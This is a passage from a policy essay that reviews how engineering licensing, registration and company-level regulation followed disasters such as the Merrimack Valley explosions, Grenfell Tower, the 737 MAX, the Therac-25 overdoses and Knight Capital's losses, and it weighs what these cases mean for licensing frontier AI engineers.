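Governor Charlie Baker sent the legislature a bill six days later. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5005* (2018), the House passed a new draft on December 20 and the Senate followed a week later. The Senate took its last vote at 1:13 p.m. on December 31 and Baker signed it at 2:14 p.m., as the Worcester Business Journal's *Baker signs gas safety bill* reports. The law came 109 days after the explosions and 47 days after the recommendation.

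The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Further Providing for the Safety of the Commonwealth's Natural Gas* (2018) was easy to write. It has two short sections. One adds an exception to the existing exemption, and the other requires a professional engineer's stamp on gas companies' plans for work that "could pose a material risk to public safety". The state already had a licensing board, an exam and a supply of licensed engineers. Legislators also had an official diagnosis from a body with no stake in the outcome. Their two-year session was about to end, after which someone would have had to file the bill again.

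They saved time by leaving the hardest question, which work is risky enough to need an engineer's stamp, to the Department of Public Utilities. The law took effect at once, but according to ACEC/MA, the state's association of engineering firms, the department did not complete its regulations until September 2021, more than two and a half years later.

NSPE also had its remedy ready before the explosions. Its *After Disaster, Massachusetts Funds Gas Pipeline Study* (2019) reports that the society spent several weeks discussing licensing with NTSB staff and gave them its position statement against exemptions. The NTSB's November report quotes NSPE's argument, and the explosions gave the society an example that was hard for legislators to ignore.

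The law was narrower than the recommendation. It covered only gas companies' work that posed a material risk, and left the exemption in place for other utilities. The NTSB accepted this as good enough.

It is less clear that a seal would have prevented the explosions. According to the board's final report, NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), two of the employees required to review and sign off on the project were licensed PEs, but neither was in responsible charge of it or had to stamp anything. Supporters of licensing can reasonably argue that an engineer who must put a personal seal on a plan may look at it harder. But the company's electronic maps did not show the sensing lines, and the department that looked after the pressure regulators took no part in the review. A construction manager who knew that the lines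 had to be moved, and had sent an email about it, signed the reviews without objecting.

The NTSB blamed the accident on weak engineering management and on a gas system without adequate protection against high pressure. It asked for equipment that would still protect the system after a single mistake. Columbia Gas used to post a technician at a pressure gauge during this kind of work, but stopped about four years before the accident. Resuming the practice might have limited the damage no matter who drew up the plan, as odorant in the gas would have at the New London school.

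### Other states and Congress

In September 2019 the NTSB asked the other states with an exemption to end it for gas projects. It first counted 31 such states and later corrected the number to 34. According to ENR's *Mass. Gas Leak Follows NTSB Final Report Call for Reforms*, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg said that "in all 50 states you have to have a license to cut hair", but that most states let people design gas systems without a license.

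Virginia enacted a law in April 2020 that requires a PE in responsible charge of any gas project that poses a material risk to the public. Utilities must justify exempting a project from this requirement. The state's licensing board drafted proposed language and the industry accepted it, according to NSPE's *Old Dominion Enacts Law on PEs and Pipeline Safety* (2020).

Elsewhere, the industry resisted more. APGA (2019), which represents publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that people with the right knowledge should check construction drawings, but told Massachusetts regulators that a PE license should not be the only way to prove that knowledge. That month, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) was considering an amendment that would have required a state-licensed PE to approve construction plans for gas distribution projects nationwide.

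The federal pipeline safety law of December 2020 left out this requirement. It asks for "qualified personnel" to review and certify construction plans, and they need not be licensed engineers. AGA (2020), the main trade association of gas utilities, told its members that negotiators had removed the references to professional engineers. PHMSA's *PIPES Act 2020 Web Chart* (2026) shows that the federal pipeline regulator was still drafting the final rule for the weaker requirement in August 2026, nearly eight years after the explosions.

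### Grenfell Tower and the fire engineers

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a public housing block in London, killed 72 people on June 14, 2017. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding that contractors had installed during a recent refurbishment.

Fire engineers work out how a building will contain a fire and how the people inside will get out, and set this out in a fire strategy. In the UK anyone could use the title of fire engineer, though they could join a professional register if they wanted a credential. The public inquiry into the fire found that the consultancy hired to write the fire strategy for the refurbishment had never finished it. In an early version, the consultancy wrote that the work would not make it easier for fire to spread over the outside of the building, and promised to confirm this later.

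The inquiry published its final report in September 2024, more than seven years after the fire. It recommended that the law recognize and protect the profession of fire engineer, and that an independent body set standards, keep a register and oversee members' conduct. The surveyors' body RICS notes that the inquiry also recommended a licensing scheme for the main contractors on higher-risk buildings, a duty that would fall on firms.

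The UK government published its response, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), in February 2025. It accepted the recommendation on fire engineers in full, according to the Fire Protection Association's *Government gives response to Grenfell Inquiry recommendations*, and appointed a panel of experts that April. The panel's December 2025 statement on what a competent fire engineer should know advised that only registered engineers be allowed to prepare a fire strategy, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Grenfell Phase 2 Progress Report*. That would avoid the gap in California's 1947 law, which restricted who could use the title of chemical engineer but not who could do the work.

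In a policy paper, the UK Government commits to regulating both the title of fire engineer and the work. It says this will need an act of Parliament, and promises a public consultation in 2026. The plans were still only principles for a future law when the Engineering Council (2026), which oversees Britain's voluntary registers of engineers, welcomed them in April, so almost nine years after the fire, someone with no qualifications could still lawfully work as a fire engineer.

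The inquiry accounts for most of the delay, but the UK also has to decide what a fire engineer is before it can require one, which added to it. The panel found no single recognized route into fire engineering, so people with very different skills use the title, as Forsters' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry* explains. Massachusetts could require an engineer's stamp without this step because its law already defined the kind of engineer it needed.

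Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022, before the inquiry had finished. The Act created a regulator that must approve work on high-rise housing before it begins, and led to new legal duties for clients, designers and contractors. As in California after the St. Francis Dam failure, outside approval of the structure was a more direct response than a register of engineers. The inquiry's findings also give some reason to doubt how much a register can do. The inquiry held that the architects of the refurbishment bore a very significant degree of responsibility for the disaster, although architects in the UK already had a protected title and a statutory register. Manufacturers had also misled their customers about how their products behaved in a fire, which even a well-qualified fire engineer might not have discovered.

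### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an updated version of a much older airliner. Boeing had to mount its larger engines further forward, which sometimes made the nose pitch up. *Boeing 737 MAX*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, describes how Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. In the version Boeing first sold, a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly when the plane was flying normally. Two planes crashed as a result, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

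The aircraft's designers, like many engineers in American industry, did not need a state license. According to *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk*, an opinion article in Machine Design by a supporter of licensing, Boeing said its engineers had reported that licensed professional engineers were not needed in aircraft design. The aircraft did need a type certificate from the FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

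Congress had been trying to make certification simpler and faster, but the crashes led it to turn to safety and oversight during the plane's 20-month grounding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Victims' families lobbied hard for a new law, and Boeing engineers came forward as whistleblowers. The Senate Commerce Committee heard that managers had ignored warnings from engineers with specialized knowledge and put production staff under "relentless" schedule pressure.

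Sharma expects a professional license to help in these circumstances by giving an engineer grounds to refuse. Congress tried to protect engineers in another way, through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020 and extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. The act also barred managers from interfering with the employees who check designs for the FAA, and gave the agency a say in who those employees are.

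Most of the act's other duties fall on the company. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot, and large manufacturers must run a formal system for managing safety risks. One penalty does depend on a personal license. The FAA must revoke the airline pilot's certificate of anyone who, acting for a manufacturer, knowingly makes a false statement to the agency about a safety-critical system. An engineer who made the same false statement could be fined but would have no professional license to lose.

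Only one person, Mark Forkner, stood trial over the crashes. He had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, and prosecutors accused him of misleading the FAA about MCAS so that airlines would not have to pay for more pilot training. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how much they had changed the software, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a federal jury in Texas acquitted him of all four counts of fraud. Boeing had settled a criminal charge the year before for more than $2.5 billion, in an agreement stating that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA.

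Forkner's acquittal did not settle whether any of the people who designed and approved MCAS had, as individuals, fallen below the standards of their profession. He had not designed the software, and prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he intended to defraud someone. A licensing board might have settled the question. The Missouri board had needed to show only that the Hyatt Regency engineers were grossly negligent. But no board could hold a similar hearing on the people responsible for MCAS, so no public body ever decided the question.

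### Why Congress did not license aircraft designers

| Disaster | New requirement | Who must meet it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | PE certifies casing and cement | A licensed engineer, as part of the company's permit | 49 days for the notice, 177 for the rule |
| Merrimack Valley | PE stamps risky gas plans | A licensed engineer working for the gas company | 109 days |
| Grenfell Tower | Registration of fire engineers (planned) | The individual engineer | No law by April 2026, almost nine years on |
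| 737 MAX | Disclosure, safety management and tighter control of delegated checks | Mainly the manufacturer | 21 months after the second crash |

Company size does not explain the difference. BP was larger than Boeing in 2010, but the government still made it get an engineer to certify its wells.

Massachusetts acted quickly in large part because it had only a narrow exemption to close, but the other two cases involved no such exemption. The Interior Department added a certificate to a permit that companies already needed, and the UK is regulating a profession that had never had a license. The Interior Department's rule also weakens the argument that aircraft safety is a federal matter while engineering licenses belong to the states. That federal rule relied on state licenses, and the FAA could have done the same.

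It made more difference whether the industry already had licensed engineers to draw on. Oil and gas companies already employed PEs or could hire them. Few aircraft designers had ever needed a license, so a sudden requirement would have left Boeing without enough people allowed to do the work. But a shortage of licensed engineers mostly affects how long a government needs to bring in a requirement. Congress could have given the industry ten years to comply, and the UK intends to regulate fire engineers even though it has to define the profession first.

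The kind of document that an engineer would sign probably mattered most. A well design, a plan for replacing a gas main and a fire strategy each concern one site, and one competent person can understand all of it. Aircraft certification also produces many signed documents, but the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX concluded that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The danger came from a combination of the software, its reliance on one sensor, optimistic assumptions about how fast pilots would react, and a decision not to tell them about the system. Different people were responsible for each part. A frontier AI model is more like an airliner than a gas main in this respect, because separate teams choose its data, training and safeguards.

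Personal licensing is possible even when a large team designs the product. Under the rule that ASCE's committee applied after the Hyatt Regency collapse, Boeing's chief project engineer could have been held responsible for the whole design, and a license might have made that engineer ask more questions. But Congress had an easier option, because the FAA already licensed the aircraft and supervised the manufacturer.

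Having plans that an engineer can check and engineers available to check them does not guarantee a licensing requirement either. Gas companies had plans that one engineer could check, the country had plenty of licensed engineers to do it, and two states had already required it. Congress still left the PE requirement out of the pipeline safety law, after the industry had objected to making the license compulsory. That law and the aircraft certification law were parts of the same spending bill, which President Trump signed on December 27, 2020.

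## The attempt to license software engineers

Programmers are the closest precedent for AI engineers. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013, but hardly anyone applied. The best-known software accidents had happened more than ten years before the Texas decision, and authorities had responded by regulating a machine and its manufacturer.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government. It could treat a patient with a beam of electrons or convert the beam into X-rays to reach deeper tissue. Hospitals installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987.

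In March 1986 a man came to a clinic in Tyler, Texas, for treatment after back surgery. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. One part of the software had already begun to set the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and it did not register the correction. Another part detected the change and moved the equipment in the beam's path to the position for electrons. The machine then fired with mismatched settings. It displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed too low a dose, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The prescription was for 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, who died within three weeks.

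AECL had told the clinic that an overdose was impossible. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, and found that it appeared only when someone typed quickly.

A single programmer had written the software over several years. When a patient's lawyers asked AECL employees about the programmer's education and experience, none could tell them anything. Licensing would at least have left a record of these qualifications. But Leveson and Turner also describe an older machine, the Therac-20, where the same error hurt nobody because separate hardware stopped the beam. At the University of Chicago, its only symptom was blown fuses whenever a new class of students used the machine. AECL had left much of this hardware protection out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A better-qualified programmer might not have had the authority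 to change that decision, which concerned the design of the whole machine.

None of the measures taken to make the machine safer applied to programmers. In February 1987 the FDA used its existing power to declare a medical device defective and asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The Canadian government did the same. The FDA insisted on hardware that would prevent an overdose even if the software failed. Hospitals that owned the machine had formed a users' group, which pressed AECL for further changes.

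Leveson and Turner wrote that more accidents like the Therac-25 radiation overdoses would make certification of software engineers "inevitable". The accidents continued, but no general requirement for programmers to be certified ever came. In *The Therac-25* (2017), a review of the thirty years since, Nancy Leveson reported many more radiation overdoses and called the FDA's later follow-through weak.

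### Texas makes software a branch of engineering

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognized software engineering as a distinct branch of engineering. *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999), by the board's former executive director, explains the decision without mentioning an accident. So many people called themselves software engineers that the state's restrictions on the word "engineer" could have become an "undue business hardship". The board had also been licensing people who wrote software for almost forty years under other headings, such as electrical engineering, and wanted to simplify the process. However, its representatives told the ACM, a society of computer scientists, that they wanted to assure public safety. The two explanations are compatible, since Texas law requires the board's rules to concentrate on protecting the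 public.

There was no software exam, so the board required long experience. Applicants needed a suitable degree, references from nine people, and 16 years of engineering work, or 12 if they had an accredited engineering degree. According to Speed, software for power systems and mechanical devices counted as engineering, while most business and financial software did not. By 2011, however, the board's description of the field included financial systems and user interfaces, as quoted in *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012).

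Some Texas politicians thought the board had moved too early. A 1999 bill from state senator Gonzalo Barrientos, *S.B. No. 1353*, would have stopped the board from regulating software engineering until there was a suitable exam and at least four universities had offered accredited degrees for three years. It would also have exempted everyone already working in the field. The board went on licensing people without an exam, so the bill evidently failed.

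### The computing societies disagree

ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, part of an international association of electrical engineers, had worked together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession. They were writing a code of ethics and a guide to what a software engineer should know. Texas then asked them to help design a licensing exam. ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing, and in June 2000 ACM left the joint committee because the committee's work had become too closely tied to the Texas plan. The IEEE Computer Society stayed and later helped create the exam.

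*Not Now, Not Like This*, a column in ACM's magazine, gives the council's reasons. Nobody knew how to write a test that would show whether a person's programs would be safe, because software had nothing like a building code. The Texas license also covered only consultants, not employees of the companies that made dangerous systems. Several council members also worried that bodies that depended on licensing fees might see programmers as new customers, because traditional branches of engineering were attracting relatively fewer people.

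ACM also asked a task force to look at software that could kill people. Leveson co-chaired it, and by then she had come to oppose the license. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) reports that the task force unanimously rejected the PE license as impractical and ineffective. Every applicant would have to pass a general exam that included fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which would leave less time to study computing. Examiners typically took three years to update a test. They used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had sued over subjective grading, and it was hard to see how such questions could measure skill in designing safe software. A company with offices in several states might also need its engineers to hold a license in each.

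Knight and Leveson also worried that a license would expose programmers to malpractice suits. Juries and insurers might then gradually decide what good engineering was, even where engineers disagreed. Sharma counts exposure to such suits as a benefit of licensing AI engineers.

The best reply to ACM came from a software engineer, Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*. He conceded that a license guarantees nothing, but argued that a college degree doesn't either, and that medical licensing improves a patient's odds even though some doctors are incompetent. He expected a license to force the field to write down what it knew, and warned that if computing societies refused to help, other groups would write the rules for them. In Texas, Bagert (1999) wrote in *Licensing software engineers* that licensing seemed inevitable, and he wanted the IEEE Computer Society to lead the work. White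 and Simons (2002), ACM's chief executive and a former ACM president, did not accept that the field needed a license to mature, and wrote that a field "does not need licensing to be a profession".

Frailey was right that a license need not guarantee safety, since no state could license surgeons by that standard. ACM's objection about who would need the license was much stronger. Knight and Leveson found that virtually everyone who designed or wrote safety-critical software would be exempt, and Frailey himself expected the legal requirement to be very limited. But this objection applied only to the proposed license, because a legislature could have narrowed the exemption.

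Kennedy and Vardi, two professors at Rice University in Houston, had opposed the license from the start because they feared it would make universities teach a rigid curriculum. After four years, they were pleased to report in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002) that it had had "practically no effect". No student had asked them about it, and former students said it was invisible in the Texas software industry. Rice did rename its software engineering course "software construction".

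### An exam that few people took

According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), the Texas board stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006 and required candidates to take an exam in another branch of engineering. (Laplante and colleagues say that Texas stopped licensing them altogether in 2009, until a software exam was ready.) The board, the IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA and NSPE formed a consortium to ask for a national exam. NCEES, the council of state licensing boards, agreed after the consortium showed that at least ten states would offer the exam and that many universities had accredited degree programs in software engineering.

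To decide what to test, the exam's designers surveyed people who worked in software. They emailed the survey to 4,386 working addresses and got 323 complete replies, 64 of them from licensed engineers. The resulting plan had 80 questions. Requirements, meaning what a program is supposed to do, had the largest share at 17%. Design had 14%, as did safety, security and privacy. Testing had 12% and construction 11%. Maintenance, configuration management, engineering processes and quality assurance had 8% each. The people who answered the survey would have given safety, security and privacy a little under 10%, but the committee raised that share.

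The exam sensibly gave the most weight to requirements, since Leveson and Turner had pointed out that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes there rather than from errors in the code. The choice of topics also partly answered ACM's complaint that nobody could say what a software engineer should know, though a multiple-choice test could measure only basic competence.

NCEES first gave its software engineering exam in 2013, and only 81 people took it in the first five years. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 55 for naval architecture and 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. Its committee reviewed the software exam in January 2018 and recommended ending it. NCEES gave the exam for the last time in April 2019.

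Tim Miller, the NCEES official in charge of exams, gave two explanations. Few people with software degrees were taking the general exam that came first, so few could go on to the professional one. He also said that if state boards did not regulate the work, "it's tough to get people to take the exam". Laplante and colleagues had expected ten states to start requiring licenses in 2013 for some people who build software that could affect public health, safety or welfare. But the consortium had shown only that those states would offer the exam, not that they would require anyone to take it.

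The general exam was an obstacle. Collins, an engineering dean who sits on IEEE-USA's licensing committee, notes that many competent software engineers have backgrounds that do not prepare them for it. Those who can pass it can still become licensed engineers through the computer engineering exam, which covers software for machines and devices.

### Why programmers had no reason to apply

Most American programmers work on their employer's products, so in Texas the industrial exemption covers them. Speed advised them to stay within it by practicing "title abstinence", which meant never calling themselves engineers outside work. For most employees this was far easier than spending years getting a license that would not let them do anything new at work.

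Knight and Leveson expected licensed software engineers to need malpractice insurance, and noted that premiums in some professions reached $50,000 a year. An employee without a license avoided the licensing fees, the exams and most of the malpractice risk.

The exemption discourages some kinds of engineers from getting licensed more than others. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers had a PE license, compared with about 10% of electrical engineers. Civil engineers often need one because officials will not accept plans for a road or public building without a licensed engineer's approval. No comparable office required a licensed engineer to approve a program before its release, so software companies had little need for licensed engineers.

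British experience suggests that an easier exam would not have been enough. By 1999, software engineers in the UK had been able to become Chartered Engineers for about a decade, based on their education, training and experience. Trevor Burridge, a British consultant, wrote in a note published with Speed's article that only a small minority did so. Employers advertised for people who knew C++ or Java, not for chartered engineers. Few engineers had the title because they saw no benefit in it, so employers had no reason to ask for it.

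### Alberta and the word "engineer"

Canada's engineering bodies put more effort into controlling the title "software engineer." In the late 1990s they sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for offering a software engineering program outside its engineering faculty, though the two sides later agreed to mediation. In 1999, British Columbia and Ontario announced that they would license software engineers under new criteria, and Ontario no longer required an accredited engineering degree.

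The most important dispute was in Alberta, where the engineering regulator, APEGA, held that people could not call themselves software engineers without registering with it. In 2022 the heads of Alberta technology companies complained to the premier that this made it hard to recruit, because companies elsewhere used the title freely. APEGA asked a court to stop Jobber, an Edmonton company that makes software for home-service businesses, from using the title. In November 2023 the court refused. It found that Jobber's employees were not practicing engineering as the law defined it, and saw no evidence that the title had harmed or misled the public. Soon afterwards the province changed the law to let people use "software engineer" without registering.

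Neither side was responding to an accident. The regulator was defending a title, and the companies had a practical complaint that politicians could easily satisfy. The judgment might have been different for a company that wrote software for pipelines or medical devices, but the regulator had chosen a case about software for scheduling and invoicing.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines canceled thousands of flights. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike found that the update had made the company's program look for a 21st piece of data when the program had only 20. Automatic checks had missed the mistake, and CrowdStrike had sent the update to customers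 everywhere without trying it on a small group first.

In September a House subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike executive about how the company tested and released updates. The Department of Transportation investigated Delta over its treatment of passengers. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia, where a judge in May 2025 let most of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence. The next month a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by passengers. Some commentators revived the idea of licensing programmers, but no American legislature appears to have acted on it.

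The outage was sudden, harmful and known to everyone at once, much like Birkland's focusing events. But few people were ready to use it to argue for a license. ACM had opposed the idea for 25 years, and NCEES had given up its exam for lack of candidates. A licensed engineer might have insisted on releasing the update in stages, but a regulator or a large customer could also require CrowdStrike to do that without licensing anyone.

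### What the record means for AI engineers

In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Hadley (2022), a data scientist at the research institute RTI International, compared nine policies for making AI development more responsible. She concluded that the history of software licensing did "not suggest a promising outcome" for AI developers. She rated the barriers to licensing or certifying them as high, the likelihood that people would do it voluntarily as low, and the potential benefit as medium. She thought audits before release and accountability afterwards would probably do more good, though they also faced high barriers. She based these ratings on her own judgment of the literature and did not measure any of them.

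Her pessimism is justified for a license that most people can ignore. The software exam is good evidence that engineers will not volunteer for one in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence about a license that people must have to work, because American programmers never faced such a requirement on any scale. It also doesn't show whether licensed programmers write safer software. Hadley makes a similar distinction, writing that a mandate for particular roles, products or industries would probably be needed. When she wrote, US financial regulators already required some people who write trading software to register.

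Several causes of the failure would also hinder the licensing of AI engineers. An industrial exemption like the one in Texas would cover most AI engineers too. Experts agree even less about how to make a frontier model safe than they did about how to make software safe in 1999. Updating an exam every three years was too slow for software then, and AI companies now release new models every few months. Deciding who needed a license would be at least as hard as it was for software, where Knight and Leveson asked whether the requirement should cover testers, project managers and people who set up spreadsheets.

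Other causes came from the way American states license engineers, and a new law could avoid them. If Congress created a federal license, as Sharma proposes, engineers would not have to apply in several states. The exam could omit thermodynamics. Employers would also care about the license if the law required it. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, for example, oil companies needed a PE's certificate to get a drilling permit.

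Such a law would be easier to enforce because there are few frontier companies. A regulator could not have checked the credentials of everyone who wrote software in Texas, but it could ask each frontier company to name the engineers responsible for each new model. An exam would probably attract enough candidates to keep going. The naval architecture exam had only 55 first-time candidates in April 2017, and the frontier companies employ far more engineers than that. But if the law required a license only for the person who approves a release, there might be no more candidates than there were for the software exam.

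But having so few companies also makes them easier to regulate directly. The FDA did not need to know who had programmed the Therac-25, because one company made the machine and could tell every hospital to stop using it. A government that can identify every frontier developer can likewise order a company to withdraw a model or test it again. The best remaining reason to license the engineers as well is Sharma's argument that someone inside the company should be able to refuse an order before the model is released. The software license never tested that idea, because employees did not need a license and their managers could give the work to someone without one.

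## Finance: registering the authors of trading software and naming responsible managers

Hardly anyone was signing up for the national software engineering exam when some programmers at American brokerage firms had to start taking a different one. Since January 30, 2017, the people chiefly responsible for a firm's trading programs have had to pass an exam and register with FINRA, a private body that regulates brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). British regulators instead make banks name the manager responsible for each part of the business, including its computers, and can fine a manager who did too little to prevent a failure there.

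### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down almost 1,000 points. In a joint report, the SEC and the futures regulator traced the start of this "Flash Crash" to a mutual fund company selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures by computer. Its program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed traders raised the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves, so the program sold faster still.

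Six months later the SEC adopted its market access rule. Brokers must have automatic controls that block mistaken orders and orders above preset limits, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, before the crash, so the crash can at most have helped get it adopted.

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a firm that handled around a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a program called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and counted the shares it had traded, so that it would stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another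 part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would begin on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

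On August 1, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled and kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and another $3.15 billion in short positions. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

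The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it, and no firm-wide limit that stopped trading automatically. The chief executive's certification for 2012 was also defective because it did not state that the controls complied with the rule. The SEC made Knight pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The rule already required the chief executive to sign the certification personally, but this did not prevent the loss, and the SEC brought its case against the firm alone.

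### Who has to register with FINRA

FINRA requires people to register if they are "primarily responsible" for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, or if they supervise such work from day to day. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2016) sets out the rule. Nobody may do this work for a member firm without registering, so the registration is a license in the sense used here.

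A program counts as a strategy if it generates or routes orders automatically, but not if it only suggests trades or passes a customer's whole order to an exchange. A modification is significant if it changes the strategy's logic, for example by switching the stock index it uses as a benchmark. Buying the same data from a different supplier generally is not a significant change.

On a typical team, the trader who decides what the program should do and the lead developer who oversees the coding must both register. Junior programmers do not have to, and neither does the lead developer's boss unless that person directs the work day to day. FINRA wanted firms to have somebody who understood both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the program would comply with the law as well as make money. Programmers at an outside company are exempt because they do not work for a member firm,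 but a member firm's employee who directs them in building a custom program must register.

FINRA described a responsibility and left each firm to identify the people who had it. This spared FINRA from deciding who belongs to a profession, which is one of the hardest parts of licensing AI engineers. FINRA's test depends on who actually has the knowledge and responsibility, so a firm could not avoid the rule by changing job titles, though it might be tempted to name someone more convenient.

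The exam is the Series 57, according to the National Law Review, and human traders take it too. It covers securities regulation, and those who pass must keep up with changes through continuing education. It does not test whether they can write reliable software. FINRA reasoned that a trading program does a trader's job, so the person behind it should know the rules a trader must know.

Registration would have been of limited use at Knight. FINRA confirmed that its rule covers a system that breaks a customer's order into smaller ones, as Knight's did, so Knight's lead developer would have had to register. The technician who missed the eighth server would not have had to, because FINRA exempts staff who only install finished programs in a firm's systems. Studying for an exam on securities law also doesn't teach anyone to delete old code or ask a colleague to check an installation. At best,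 a registered developer might have noticed that Knight's controls fell short of the market access rule.

### Why FINRA acted, and who objected

FINRA gave misconduct in automated trading, not the accidents, as its reason for the proposal. *Regulatory Notice 15-06* (2015), the first published version, and the 2016 filing both cite problems FINRA had seen, such as "wash sales", in which the same party is on both sides of a trade, and failures to mark short sales as the law requires. Neither document names the Flash Crash or Knight. FINRA pointed out that a program can break the law without malfunctioning. It blamed the misconduct partly on developers who did not know securities law, and feared that some might say they did not have to know it.

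The immediate push came from the SEC. In September 2014 FINRA announced that its board had approved the plan along with several others. Its chief executive, Richard Ketchum, said the board was responding to two speeches that the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, had given earlier that year. In the first, *Enhancing Our Equity Market Structure*, White (2014) warned that technology can let severe problems develop very quickly, and mentioned recent "systems events" at exchanges and brokers, probably with Knight in mind. She asked her staff for ways to improve how firms manage the risks of their trading algorithms, but did not propose an exam for programmers, which FINRA seems to have added itself.

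The speeches also came soon after the publication of *Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis's bestseller about high-speed trading, as *SEC Chair White Sets Equity Market Structure Agenda* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) notes. White insisted that the markets were not rigged, which suggests how much the book was on people's minds. An article in The Hedge Fund Journal connects the FINRA rule to high-profile disruptions from automated trading, and they were surely part of the background. But FINRA's board acted more than two years after Knight's loss and more than four after the Flash Crash, and its rule is mainly about illegal trading. The accidents look more like a contributing cause than the main one.

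FINRA received six letters about its first proposal. The sharpest came from Susquehanna, a large trading firm, which wrote that the rule "would create more problems than it seeks to remedy" (Zagger, 2015, *FINRA's Plan For Algorithmic Developers Gets Mixed Reviews*). Susquehanna expected good developers to avoid firms where they would have to register, which would leave less qualified people to write the programs and might make the market less stable. It thought strong technical controls would do more, perhaps combined with training for developers and supervision by registered colleagues. FINRA replied that controls and education were both necessary, and that training within the firm could not replace an exam.

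FIA PTG (2015), a group of firms that trade with their own money, was more receptive. It supported an exam for those primarily responsible but did not want FINRA to prescribe exactly who they were. Different people often build the parts of a trading system that process market data, manage orders and limit risk, so an outsider could not easily tell who was responsible for the whole system. The group also wanted to include partly automated systems, which it thought often carried the same risks, but FINRA kept its narrower definition for the time being. FINRA also rejected suggestions from Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, to concentrate on the firms with the most influence on the market and to give the rule an expiry date.

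The SEC received only one letter when it asked for comments on the final version, and that letter was supportive, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule* (2016). The computing societies had argued for years about licensing programmers. This proposal probably met less resistance because it required only a few people on each team to take an existing exam.

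It is hard to tell whether the rule has worked. FINRA asked firms how many people it would affect, but none gave a figure, and FINRA said it could not produce a reliable estimate itself. There seems to be no published study of whether trading programs have caused fewer legal violations since 2017. Without one, the case for the exam is mostly that it costs little and ought to help.

The rule also left out some important firms. Hudson River Trading told the SEC that its brokerage typically took part in more than 5% of US share trading but was exempt from joining FINRA because it traded almost entirely on exchanges. So FINRA's exam requirement did not apply to its programmers, although the exchanges could impose their own requirements. White had asked her staff in 2014 to propose ending a similar exception, but the SEC did not narrow it until 2023.

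### The Senior Managers and Certification Regime

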